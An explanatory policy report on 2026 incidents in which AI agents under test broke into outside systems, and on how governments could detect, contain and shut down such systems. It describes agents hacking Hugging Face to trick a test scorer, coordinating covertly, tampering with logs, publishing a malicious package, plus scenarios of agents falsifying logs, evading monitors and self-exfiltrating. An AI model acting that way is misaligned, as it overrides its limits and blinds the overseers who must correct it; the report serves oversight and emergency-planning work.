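# Government responses to AI systems with uncontrolled network access: emergency powers, critical-infrastructure rules and international coordination

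## What is uncontrolled network access, and has it happened?

Uncontrolled network access is an AI system's ability to reach and act on outside computers without its operator's authorisation or effective supervision. An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools that let it carry out tasks on computers and networks by itself. It writes commands, runs them, reads the output and tries again, sometimes for days, and usually no person watches each step. Companies use agents to write software and search for security flaws, and both kinds of work bring an agent into contact with other machines.

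Such an event first raises practical questions for a government about who will notice it and who can stop it. Legal questions arise when the party able to stop the system will not, or when stopping it means cutting off networks or power that other people depend on. Until the summer of 2026, the subject was largely confined to laboratory experiments and scenario papers. Then, between 21 July and 5 August, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that their models had broken into outside organisations' systems during tests.

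### A wide and a narrow definition

The policy literature treats uncontrolled network access as part of a larger problem, loss of control. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study for the US research institute RAND, defines this as situations in which human oversight "fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI", with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. The definition does not mention whether control is regained, so an agent that its developer switches off after a day can still meet it if the consequences could have been catastrophic. The system responsible is usually called a "rogue AI", a term that implies nothing about intentions.

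The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review written for policymakers, uses a stricter definition. One or more systems must be operating outside anyone's control, and regaining control must be "either extremely costly or impossible". The review treats such scenarios as hypothetical and distinguishes them from everyday cases in which a current system does something its developer or user did not intend. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes a similar condition, "no clear path to regaining control".

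Some American legislators have proposed a broader definition of loss of control. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the safety organisation Apollo Research, compared a range of definitions, including the one in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal. Under the bill, a system is out of control if it operates beyond the scope its designers intended or departs from their rules. The list of alternatives ends with unpredictable behaviour "so as to be harmful to humanity", and lawyers could argue over whether that phrase limits the whole list or only the last item. If it limits only the last item, the definition would cover a coding agent that edits the wrong file.

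These differences matter once a statute uses the term, because the definition can become a trigger, meaning the finding or event that the law requires before an authority may use an emergency power. A trigger based on the Safety Report's definition would come late, because the authority would have to show that control was already close to irrecoverable. One based on the definition in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill might be met every day. RAND's wording suits emergency planning better than either, but "potentially catastrophic" leaves much open to dispute, and Somani and colleagues themselves point out that no clear thresholds exist for when an incident should set off an emergency response.

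Stix and colleagues propose grading events by severity, meaning how many people suffer and how badly, and persistence, meaning how hard the harm is to interrupt. "Deviation" covers harm or inconvenience below the economic threshold that US homeland security agencies use for a national-level event. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, with human extinction as the example. The group acknowledges that these boundaries are rough. It placed twelve scenarios from the literature on arbitrary scales and used economic impact as a proxy for both measures.

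### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The largest incident of 2026 began in July during a test in which OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was measuring how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to find out what they were capable of. The models were not supposed to have internet access, but they obtained it.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that on 9 July an agent took control of part of an application run by a customer of the cloud provider Modal. On 10 July agents assembled working login credentials for Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. On 11 July they were running commands on its production servers, and by 12 July they had administrator-level or equivalent access to several of its server clusters and had gathered further credentials in four regions. An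 internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release drove most of this activity.

METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, separately examined the agents' behaviour. They counted about 1,200 agents that used an unauthorised message board between 7 and 13 July, about 700 of which joined the attack on Hugging Face (summarised in Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). The goal the agents gave most often in their written reasoning was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. The effort gained nothing. OpenAI found that most of the agents already had the answer they needed, and that its scorer did not perform the check they were trying to defeat.

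The two organisations took no payment and worked from about 1,300 transcripts, but their agreement with OpenAI excluded the extent of the intrusion and the quality of the safeguards. The number of agents and their apparent purpose therefore have independent support, while the account of what the agents reached comes from the two companies concerned.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, says that automated monitoring raised the first alarm. The company lost a limited set of internal datasets and several service credentials. It closed the point of entry, rebuilt the affected servers, revoked credentials and reported the matter to law enforcement. It found no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets, and its own software packages were clean. From more than 17,000 recorded events, the company determined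 that an autonomous agent system had carried out the entire attack, but it could not determine whose system it was.

OpenAI could have found out earlier. In late May, one of its teams saw agents accessing the internet against the rules and leaving messages for each other. On 4 July, the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. The security team repaired it without understanding what the traffic meant, and the tests resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) interprets the company's technical report as an admission that it missed several warnings and failed to act on them. After 13 July, the agents turned to OpenAI's own network, where they eventually gained full administrator access to a research cluster. The investigation that led OpenAI to stop the test runs began only on 19 July, after a security alert. OpenAI made the connection to Hugging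 Face on 20 July and announced it the next day, five days after Hugging Face disclosed the breach, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted. OpenAI also quarantined the research model's weights, the numerical parameters a model needs to run.

For roughly a week, then, one company knew of an attack but had no way to switch off the agents. The company that could switch them off was unaware of the attack. No legal power would have shortened that week unless somebody had first put together what the two companies knew.

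### Anthropic, Meta and the UK's own tests

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to review its own test runs. It searched 141,006 runs and found six in which a model had gained unauthorised access to real systems, belonging to three organisations. The earliest dated from April. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the company had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm that ran the test environment, had left the connection open.

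The most serious of the three cases involved Claude Opus 4.7. In four runs, it attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. In all four, the model eventually identified the system as real in its written reasoning, but this did not stop the attack. In another case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public registry from which programmers install code. The package ran on 15 real systems and stayed up for about an hour before the registry's automatic defences removed it. One of those systems belonged to a security company, and the model used the company's credentials to get further into its infrastructure. The third case involved an internal research model. It began with a scan of some 9,000 targets and ended when the model concluded that the company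 it had compromised was real and stopped.

Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on 23 July, the day its review began, and notified the three organisations on 27 July. Neither of the two it reached had noticed anything. Although the damage was modest, these cases suggest that an intrusion by an agent can go undetected for months by both the victim and the developer. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' training, because the models pursued the task they were given. The false belief about the simulation supports that interpretation for much of what happened, but the interpretation fits the four Opus runs less well. At the time of its disclosure, the company was discussing an outside review with METR.

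Meta disclosed a similar incident on 5 August, involving the same contractor, and gave much the same explanation. According to Meta's statement, as reported in The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), a misconfiguration by Irregular gave a model internet access during a test, and the model exploited a security flaw in a third party's service. Meta did not name the victim. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* identifies the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and cites an unnamed person who said that it had changed the hacked company's internal systems. If that is right, the case goes beyond reading and copying data, but the claim rests on a single anonymous source.

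An incident also occurred at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models. The institute found that in 10 of the runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the live internet. It counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, whose filters against cyber misuse the institute had switched off. Scientific American reports that the institute had deliberately enabled internet access, so the agents did not break out of a restricted environment. Some sent malicious files to real people. Others planted hidden instructions meant to manipulate AI coding systems, or left behind accounts and materials that later agents could reuse. The institute was most worried by a sustained, potentially deceptive effort by Mythos 5 directed at a software maintainer, who rejected its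 code. The institute found no evidence of harm and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

### Which of these were losses of control?

The Hugging Face incident comes closest to RAND's definition. Human oversight failed for weeks, and nobody intended the result. Whether the consequences were potentially catastrophic depends on what the agents might have done with their access. Developers elsewhere download and run what Hugging Face hosts, so an intruder with administrator rights there could in principle have done damage far beyond the company. These agents were looking for test answers, which was as much luck as design. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot", which seems fair, and the incident meets the definition if one counts the damage that such access made possible.

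Anthropic's cases satisfy the part about oversight but hardly the part about catastrophe. The booby-trapped package is the most troubling of them because its spread depended on who happened to install it and no longer on the model. The UK case is an even weaker example because the institute chose to open the connection, though it expected the agents to keep to their task and they did not. There is too little evidence to judge the Meta case, since the victim is undisclosed and only one anonymous account describes altered systems.

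No incident meets the Safety Report's definition. In every case whose ending is public, someone regained control by ordinary means, such as ending a test run, revoking credentials or deleting a package. The consequences for OpenAI, which included rebuilt systems and delayed training runs, were real but not extreme. All of these events are deviations on Stix and colleagues' scale.

These events can also be sorted by cause. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, separates adversarial loss of control, in which a system resists attempts to restrain it and adapts to them, from accidental loss of control, which arises from the way systems are coupled and ends when someone breaks the coupling. His examples of the accidental kind include groups of agents that interact too fast for people to supervise. July's events had features of both kinds, so a planner who expected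 only one would have misjudged them. When OpenAI's repairs wiped the agents' message board, the agents had a new one by 8 July, and Greenblatt describes attempts to tamper with logs and transcripts. Yet he found few signs that the agents were trying to deceive people, and their aim throughout was to pass a test.

### Who is able to stop the system

For a government, it matters more where the system is running and who can shut it down. These two factors define three cases that call for different responses.

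In the mildest case, an agent oversteps while its developer can still stop it. Every incident described above is of this kind. The models ran in environments that a developer or a testing body could shut down, and Anthropic states that its models did not copy themselves out. A government that learns of such an event needs to contact a company it can identify and, at most, issue it an order. Ending the run does not recover stolen credentials, and accounts or footholds on other people's machines stay in place until the machines' owners remove them.

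The developer's cooperation helps much less when the system runs on hardware that the developer does not control. This could happen because someone stole the weights or a model copied itself, but the most common route is legal. The developer publishes the weights, and anyone may run them. When Hugging Face was attacked, the commercial models it first used to analyse the attack would not process the malicious code, so it ran GLM-5.2, a model with published weights, on its own machines. No provider could block that work or have halted the model if it had misbehaved. In such cases, the host, the firm whose data centre runs the system, can shut it down, but an authority has to identify the host before it can order anything. OpenAI expects many outside models, including open-source ones, to reach capabilities comparable to those of July soon.

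An AI system with copies in many countries would be the hardest to contain, because removing one copy leaves the rest running and no single government has authority over all the hosts. Evidence that current systems could spread this way is weak. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that models could not reliably complete key steps of self-replication, such as passing the identity checks needed to rent cloud computing, although in one laboratory study a model copied to new servers the code and weights that researchers had presented as its own. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies and rated loss of control as a whole "weakly plausible". It rated autonomous replication only "speculative", because the two studies on replication had opposing results. These ratings grade the quality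 of the evidence, not the probability of either outcome. The review also covers only systems available up to mid-2025, which it describes as a generation out of date.

The summer's incidents change how that evidence should be read. A common weakness of the older studies, as Uuk and colleagues stress, is that artificial laboratory settings may not predict behaviour in the real world. The companies' tests were also artificial, but the agents broke into real servers. The Safety Report concluded in February that agents could not yet operate autonomously for long, but in July agents kept an intrusion going for days by pooling their work. Identity checks also look less reliable than they did. Mythos 5 failed to obtain a phone number, or the money to pay for one, but still got a working account on the software registry. Opening a free account is much easier than renting a data centre, and none of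 these incidents shows that a model can spread and survive, but they do mean that studies of 2025 models offer little reassurance about those of late 2026.

All three cases differ from misuse, in which a person directs an AI system to do harm. Misuse gives the police a suspect to look for, and catching that person will often end the matter. When an agent exceeds its task, its developer usually wants it stopped as much as the victim does. But the two kinds of event look alike to the victim. Hugging Face supposed that its attacker was using either a commercial model with its safeguards broken or an open-weight model without any, and the attack could not be attributed until OpenAI read its own logs. An authority may well have to act before it knows whether it faces misuse or an agent that has exceeded its task.

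The categories can overlap. People might deliberately release a highly autonomous system, which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes under loss of control. They need not be malicious, since some people may come to believe that AI systems should be free of restrictions. Such a release would begin as a human decision and become the harder problem once the person responsible could no longer recall the system.

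### What officials have done

As of early October 2026, no publicly known incident had required a government to shut down an AI system. Officials responded to the summer's events with inquiries after the fact.

Hugging Face reported the break-in to law enforcement before anyone knew that the intruder came from another AI company. When OpenAI came forward, The Record reported that it was unclear whether the complaint would stand. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed there had been "no malicious intent" by OpenAI. Investigators were left with a break-in that had no obvious culprit, and the police are not the natural authority for such a case.

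Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester wrote to Meta in August and questioned whether its containment of models under test and its real-time detection of anomalies were adequate (Office of Senator Blunt Rochester, 2026). She also asked about the company's rules for authorising tests with reduced safeguards. These are sensible questions, but she cannot compel an answer alone because that power lies with committees.

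The UK institute is the only state body known to have halted any of these agents, and it needed no emergency power because the tests were its own.

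## What would it take to stop such a system?

In the summer of 2026, developers could stop their own agents because the models ran on machines they controlled. When a model runs on machines its developer does not control, someone else has to act, and the available measures are less precise and harm more uninvolved people. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, arranges these measures in six steps. Cutting the electricity comes last because it is the least precise and most damaging.

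| Step | Who acts | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detection and monitoring | Developer, deployer | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2. Voluntary network disconnection, revoking credentials | Developer, cloud provider | The agent holds passwords, access tokens or accounts that nobody knows about |
| 3. Shutting down the model | Developer | Copies already run on machines outside the developer's control |
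| 4. Shutting down the facility | Data-centre operator | The operator refuses, does not respond or is itself compromised, and a court order takes time |
| 5. Compelled network disconnection | Transit providers, internet exchanges, colocation operators | Many private firms have to act, one missed connection is a problem, and the legal powers are ill-suited, untested or both |
| 6. Cutting grid power | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the agent uses computers abroad |

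Transit providers carry traffic between networks, and colocation operators rent out space, power and connections for other firms' servers. Private firms do nearly all the work on this list. The government takes part directly only in the last step, and before that it asks or orders firms to act.

### What companies can do themselves

Stopping an AI system starts with noticing a problem. Since the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI has rebuilt its response around an AI monitor that reads its agents' written reasoning and alerts staff when an agent appears to be doing something dangerous. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), staff must then pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. Staff who are unsure must therefore pause it, whereas on 4 July the security team repaired the damage it could see and the tests resumed.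 OpenAI says the new monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, since the July agents wrote down what they were trying to do, but OpenAI is judging its own system on an attack whose course it already knew.

An agent that conceals its purpose is harder to catch. Anthropic tested its monitoring with 40 simulated attacks, which it described in a risk report on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. Axios reports that 20 of the attacks escaped detection in all ten trials and that the monitoring reliably caught only eight. METR separately spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several previously unknown weaknesses, only some of which now have patches.

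Revoking an agent's credentials does little harm to anyone else, but operators can revoke only the credentials they know about. Colgan and colleagues note that agents under test have already acquired and used credentials and accounts unknown to their operators. Companies can prepare for this. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, security specialist Jim Sherlock of ProCircular recommends giving each agent an identity separate from that of the employee who launched it, permissions limited to its task, and credentials that expire, which stop working even if everyone has forgotten about them.

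Salesforce's MuleSoft also sells a product for this step, an "Agent Kill Switch" that lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or, in an emergency, a whole company account. It then blocks the credentials the agent needs. MuleSoft claims the order holds even if the agent tries to evade it. Such a switch works on accounts that the company manages, so it would not reach an account that an agent had opened for itself with another firm, as Mythos 5 did on the software registry.

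Shutting down the model is the developer's strongest measure, but it is more disruptive because services that rely on the model may stop too. It works only on the developer's own machines or where the developer still controls the software. Colgan and colleagues point out that running a model takes far less computing power than training it. The sites that could host a runaway system are therefore smaller, more numerous and less visible than the few that could have produced it.

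### An agent on leased servers

Colgan and colleagues describe a case in which someone might want to cut the power to an AI system. The case is much less serious than a civilisational emergency, when officials might simply disregard legal obstacles. A developer licenses a closed frontier model to a mid-sized firm for private use. The firm fine-tunes the model (trains it further) for commercial cyber operations and runs the resulting agent on leased capacity in a colocation data centre. The licence governs what the firm may build and sell but gives the developer no operational control over the agent or the hardware, so the developer cannot shut the model down even before anything goes wrong.

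Over several weeks, the agent gains unauthorised access to a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems. It creates more credentials for itself under the firm's verified billing relationship, so nobody has a complete list to revoke. It starts extracting payments disguised as consulting fees. It adapts faster than the defenders, and it supplies the firm with falsified logs so that the firm's monitoring shows nothing unusual.

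The remaining measures target the data centre. Its operator could disconnect or power down the leased servers without anyone else's help, and for a system in one known place this is by far the most precise measure left. But the operator would have to act against a paying customer that has noticed nothing wrong. If the operator refuses, a court can order it to comply, and Colgan and colleagues regard the courts as the realistic route whenever private firms do not act voluntarily. Cutting the site's network connections from outside means reaching every firm that provides one. The group considers disconnecting data centres from the grid "at best a weak backstop", partly because they have their own backup power.

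Parts of this scenario have already happened. In July, agents collected credentials a region at a time, and some tried to tamper with logs. The least plausible part is that the agent would go unnoticed for weeks. False logs would deceive the firm running the agent, but not the agent's victims, who keep their own records, which is how Hugging Face found its intruder. Each of the few hundred victims would have a chance to discover the intrusion, although neither of the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed one.

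In the group's account, power cuts become relevant only when the earlier steps have failed, which could happen in four ways. The developer may be unwilling to act, for commercial or legal reasons, or it may be unable to. The agent may have turned the developer's credentials and monitoring against it. Or people may not agree quickly enough that control has been lost. Colgan and colleagues argue that a capable adversarial system would try to bring about all four at once, by deceiving, persuading or coercing the people who would otherwise order a shutdown, which makes the combination less remote than a planner might assume. The argument is sound for a system that works against its own shutdown, but when a system has merely gone too far with its task, the four failures are mostly independent and a planner can expect at least one of the early steps to work.

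### Automatic brakes or step-by-step escalation

Gruetzemacher starts from the strict definition of loss of control in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* and separates events in which regaining control is extremely costly from those in which it is impossible. If it is impossible, no response plan can help, and the only useful step is to harden infrastructure beforehand so that the situation cannot arise. His response measures are for the extremely costly events, and the right kind depends on whether the loss of control is accidental or adversarial.

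For accidental events he proposes circuit breakers, automatic mechanisms that are in place before trouble starts and are easy to reset afterwards. Stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall too fast, and nuclear reactors shut down when a safety limit is exceeded. The assumption is that things are moving too quickly or are too tightly connected, and that a pause gives people time to investigate and restore the service. An AI equivalent could limit how many decisions a group of agents may make per minute, or require them to wait for a person's approval at a certain point.

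He recommends that the response to an adversary escalate in deliberate steps, from isolating particular systems to disrupting networks and finally shutting down infrastructure. Each step needs authorisation at a higher level than the last. Officials keep each measure in force until they have verified that lifting it is safe, since an adaptive opponent would exploit a quick reset. The idea comes from the escalation ladders of nuclear strategy, though here the steps serve mainly to keep the response proportionate. Circuit breakers are politically easy to adopt and companies could install them now, whereas preparing for escalation requires a framework of national-security authorisations.

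Both kinds of response come in three classes of severity:

- **Class 0** covers measures up to the shutdown of a single data centre, including those a developer can take alone.
- **Class 1** restricts critical infrastructure. Authorities might shut down whole cloud regions, cut parts of a network off from each other or disable autonomous robots.
- **Class 2** is a widespread emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure, including power. Its effects on medical care, food and water would probably reach billions of people, so Gruetzemacher reserves it for the imminent disempowerment of humanity.

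All the responses to the 2026 incidents stayed within Class 0. The next step up is likely to be large. If shutting down one data centre does not end an event, the event probably involves many coordinated agents or many copies, and Gruetzemacher doubts that closing two or three more would be enough. An authority that had prepared only to shut down single facilities would have few other options.

Gruetzemacher's rule for choosing a class is that an incident should be doing roughly as much damage as the measure would cause. This is hard to apply during an event. The Hugging Face intrusion did modest damage, but the agents could have done far more with the access they gained. Officials will act late if they count only the damage already done, but if they count everything the agents might do, they will shut down networks over incidents that end harmlessly. Gruetzemacher also excludes detection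 and verification, so his framework has no method for telling an accident from an adversary at the outset. He acknowledges this gap, which is serious because the two diagnoses lead to opposite rules about when to restore service.

What counts as automatic is also unclear. His national circuit breakers include the legal authority to order emergency shutdowns, which somebody has to decide to use. At Class 2, he generally advises against automatic mechanisms because a false alarm would itself be a catastrophe. He makes an exception for when people can no longer carry out containment properly, and even then the threshold would have to be extreme.

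### Why containment is only half the job

Containment stops a system from spreading or acting further but may not remove it. If the system is still there when officials restore the networks or the power, it can resume where it left off. Gruetzemacher therefore puts threat neutralisation, the removal or disabling of the contained system, before any return to normal.

Stopping such a system after an accident can be as simple as disabling the mechanism its agents used to coordinate. OpenAI's experience in July suggests that even this needs care, because the company's repairs wiped the agents' message board and the agents replaced it within days.

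An adversarial system could prepare for its own removal. Gruetzemacher imagines one that scatters its weights across consumer devices and leaves behind a program that waits for signs that the restrictions are ending. He concedes that a model revived this way might run very slowly and need excessive computation. The example is speculative, but defenders commonly have to establish that nothing is left, which they cannot do just by searching and finding nothing.

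The surest remedies are drastic. Authorities could replace the affected equipment or leave some restrictions in place indefinitely, for instance by restoring power while keeping networks down. Gruetzemacher thinks this is unlikely unless the damage is already close to existential. A less drastic option is to restart data centres in a restricted diagnostic mode until checks are complete. In each case, containment does more harm the longer neutralisation takes, so before a government cuts off a network, it needs to know how it will decide to reconnect it.

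### Three last resorts

Jason Rebholz, who runs the security company Evoke, told IT Brew that a universal off switch for AI was "near impossible to implement today" and compared it to shutting down the internet globally. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND paper, examines a global internet shutdown and two other options. It assumes the worst case, in which a rogue AI has spread around the world, or soon will, and threatens both human welfare and the survival of the US government. It considers only measures the United States might take alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect, and Vermeer calls the analysis preliminary.

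#### Shutting down the internet

The internet depends on two systems for directing traffic. Through routing, independently run networks exchange information about which addresses they can reach, so that data can travel between them. The domain name system translates the names people type, such as website names, into the numeric addresses machines use.

The domain name system looks like the easier of the two to switch off. It depends on 13 root servers run by 12 operators, nine of them with headquarters in the United States and the others in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. But each root server exists in many copies, nearly 2,000 in all, and other machines keep local records of past lookups, so most lookups would probably keep working for a day. Vermeer's larger doubt is that domain names exist for people's convenience. A capable AI could store the numeric addresses instead, and the shutdown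 would then hurt the public more than the AI.

Stopping traffic through the routing system would require controlling nearly all of the largest network operators at once. Most are probably outside the United States, and no official list exists. Other networks' monitoring would also detect an anomaly this large and probably trigger automatic corrections. Vermeer thinks the approach could conceivably work for a time, but only if the AI could not set up its own routes through smaller networks.

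Physical disconnection is harder still. Networks connect at exchange points. One database lists over 1,000 with more than one connected network, and the Internet Society counts over 1,500. More than 600 submarine cables were in service or planned in early 2025. Closing a small share of these exchange points and cables would disrupt most traffic, because it is concentrated in a few of them. The rest would be rerouted, because large companies own private links, satellites bypass the cables, and connections within each country would survive. A full disconnection would involve thousands of people at hundreds of sites, and Vermeer judges it physically impossible within any useful timeframe.

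Even a partial shutdown would do great harm. Financial systems, public safety services, traffic control, the military and the control systems of power and water plants all depend on the internet to some degree. The people hunting for the rogue AI would also have to organise their work without the internet. Even if everything went as planned, the AI would be contained but still present on every machine it had reached.

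#### An electromagnetic pulse

A nuclear warhead detonated in space sends out an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics over a wide area below. Vermeer estimates that it would take roughly 50 to 100 detonations to expose an area the size of the contiguous United States to more than three quarters of the pulse's maximum strength. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. He derived the area per detonation from a published chart, so these figures are order-of-magnitude estimates.

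Nobody knows how much equipment would fail. Ordinary building materials weaken the pulse, and those used for large data centres might do so particularly well. Power lines are more exposed, so a pulse could black out a country while leaving many of the computers intact. Vermeer sees no practical way to find out how much would fail without an actual detonation. The attack could also start a nuclear war, because it would look exactly like a first strike to other governments. He concludes that the conditions for using this option are extremely unlikely to all be met at once. The case for it seems weaker still because people would lose the power and communications they needed to respond to whatever survived.

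#### AI against AI

The third option is to use other AI systems against the rogue one. Vermeer describes "digital vermin", which would copy themselves onto computers and use up the processing capacity that the rogue AI needs, and a "hunter/killer AI", which would search for it and remove it. Neither exists, and both would have to break into machines and persist there, which is much the same behaviour that made the rogue AI dangerous.

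His main doubt is about control. A hunter under close human control may be too constrained to beat a rogue AI without such limits, and one with enough freedom to win could become a second runaway system. A built-in off switch would help defenders shut down digital vermin afterwards, but the rogue AI might find the switch and use it. The defenders' one real advantage would be that they could give their system whole data centres, while the rogue AI might have to scavenge for computing power on scattered devices.

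Vermeer rates these tools as more likely to work than the other two options, but still highly speculative. Gruetzemacher would use them later, for neutralisation, because they do not immediately cut a system off from the infrastructure it depends on. Using them later seems better, because there is more time to test and monitor the hunter once a system is contained.

### Finding the system before it moves

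Vermeer notes that where authorities can identify specific targets, better options are probably available, such as cutting power to a group of data centres. The usable measures therefore mostly depend on somebody knowing where the system is running and on the system still being there when the order takes effect. Colgan and colleagues accept this limit, writing that "pulling the plug is unlikely to work" if an agent can re-establish itself elsewhere faster than people can detect it and issue an order. Gruetzemacher describes a similar limit to his Class 1 measures, since a sophisticated adversary may have spread to consumer devices that authorities cannot easily target.

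The evidence suggests that such a system would be hard to locate. Hugging Face could not determine whose system had attacked it, and the answer came from OpenAI's logs. When a system runs on public or stolen weights, no developer has such logs, so investigators would have to trace it using only evidence from its victims.

The July timetable also gives little reason to expect a fast response. The agents went from their first outside foothold to administrator-level access at Hugging Face in three days, and another eight days passed before OpenAI connected the attack with its own tests.

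It is much less certain whether the system could have used those days to move. Colgan and colleagues write that some agents "seem to be able to transfer rapidly to almost any device". Neither the published experiments on self-replication nor the summer's incidents support a claim that strong. An agent combines a model, which at the frontier needs powerful hardware, with a much smaller program that carries out the model's commands. The claim is more convincing for the smaller program, which can run almost anywhere but is of little use once the developer cuts off the model.

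Published weights remove that protection, because an agent built on an open model can download them again wherever it finds suitable hardware instead of carrying them with it. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a Georgetown University research fellow quoted in an opinion piece from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, says vulnerable systems are now so easy to find that an AI can come across them by accident. Most of these systems could not run a large model, however, so an agent trying to move would need either a badly protected data centre or an account with a cloud provider.

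The agent in the leased-servers example has such an account. It has a verified billing relationship and an income from its victims, both of which cloud providers' identity and payment checks are meant to deny it. Nothing in the scenario explains why it would stay in one building for weeks. Power cuts and facility shutdowns are therefore most useful against a system that can do harm but has not yet prepared a second location. Gruetzemacher calls this period the "self-exfiltration window" and expects it to be short. Many simple agents spread across cloud servers and household devices would be hard to stop for a different reason. Each would be easy to remove, but there would be too many to find.

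Some measures avoid the search because they stop a system by default. Expiring credentials do this on a small scale. Gruetzemacher asks for the same property in circuit breakers, which should disconnect the system if someone tampers with them. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed the most ambitious version, AI chips that work only with a valid authorisation. An authority could withhold the authorisation without knowing where the chip was. According to Axios, versions of the technology exist, but the think tank says they need hardening against sophisticated workarounds, and countries with access to the chips would have to coordinate so that all the most advanced ones included the mechanism. Chips already in service without it would keep running.

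## How would a government find out?

An authority can order a data centre to disconnect a system only once it knows that the system has gone wrong and where it is running. Governments rarely find this out themselves. In the summer of 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute saw agents misbehave because it was running the tests, but in the other publicly known incidents officials depended on a company to tell them.

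That company might be the developer or, as with Hugging Face in July, the victim. Most reporting laws apply to only one of them, which affects what a government learns and how soon.

### What officials can see for themselves

Detection depends on developers' tests before a model's release and their monitoring afterwards. Somani and colleagues found that independent evaluators check only a limited part of this work, and that a model may behave differently in tests than in use. Researchers also disagree about which capabilities could lead to a loss of control and which warning signs matter most, so even an official with full access to a developer's records would have no accepted list of things to look for.

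Even less information is available outside the companies. No US agency can verify where the most powerful AI chips are or what is running on them, according to The Future Society, an AI governance organisation. Somani and colleagues recommend that governments track computing resources, which would at least show where a large model could run. Tracking would not show that an agent had exceeded its task, because the data centre would look much the same from the outside as before.

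*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a scenario in which AI development goes far before any official notices. A developer puts a new model to work on its own AI research, and progress speeds up tenfold. Tests suggest that the model is close to being able to deceive its evaluators reliably, but the company continues because it fears a less cautious competitor. Some worried employees want to alert the government but do not know whom to contact or whether anyone would take them seriously. The scenario is invented, but the setting is realistic, since OpenAI also never meant to release the model behind most of the July activity at Hugging Face.

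When a warning arrives, someone has to decide how serious it is. No clear threshold exists yet for an emergency response, and Somani and colleagues found that developers' published safety frameworks also disagree on how to escalate a risk. Without a clear threshold, officials are likely to use the scales they already have for ordinary cyber incidents, which mostly measure damage. An agent that read a few files and left would count as minor on such a scale, even if it had ignored its instructions and its developer had noticed nothing for weeks.

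Wasil and colleagues want governments to write down in advance the "red lines" that would activate an emergency plan. China's official guidelines for generative AI services, updated in September 2025, sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, according to Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*. But they observe that China's AI rules mainly target harmful content and security problems, so the scale probably would not help much with a runaway agent.

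### Who has to report, and how fast

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act require the developer to report incidents. The organisation whose network is affected must report under NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive; CIRCIA, the US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022; and China's measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents. The table leaves out exceptions and most definitions.

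| Law | Who reports, and to whom | What starts the deadline | Deadline | Penalty | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, to the state's Office of Emergency Services; urgent cases to a suitable public authority, such as the police | Discovering a "critical safety incident" | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers | Yes, since 1 January 2026 |
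| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers, to an office in the Department of Financial Services | Determining that a safety incident occurred | 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for repeat violations | No, from 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, to the EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Learning of a serious incident | "Without undue delay" | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes; fines possible since August 2026 |
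| EU Code of Practice | Companies that signed it, to the same authorities | Learning that their model was involved | 2 days for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for serious cybersecurity breaches; 10 or 15 for other harms | None of its own; the Act's fines apply | Yes, but voluntary |
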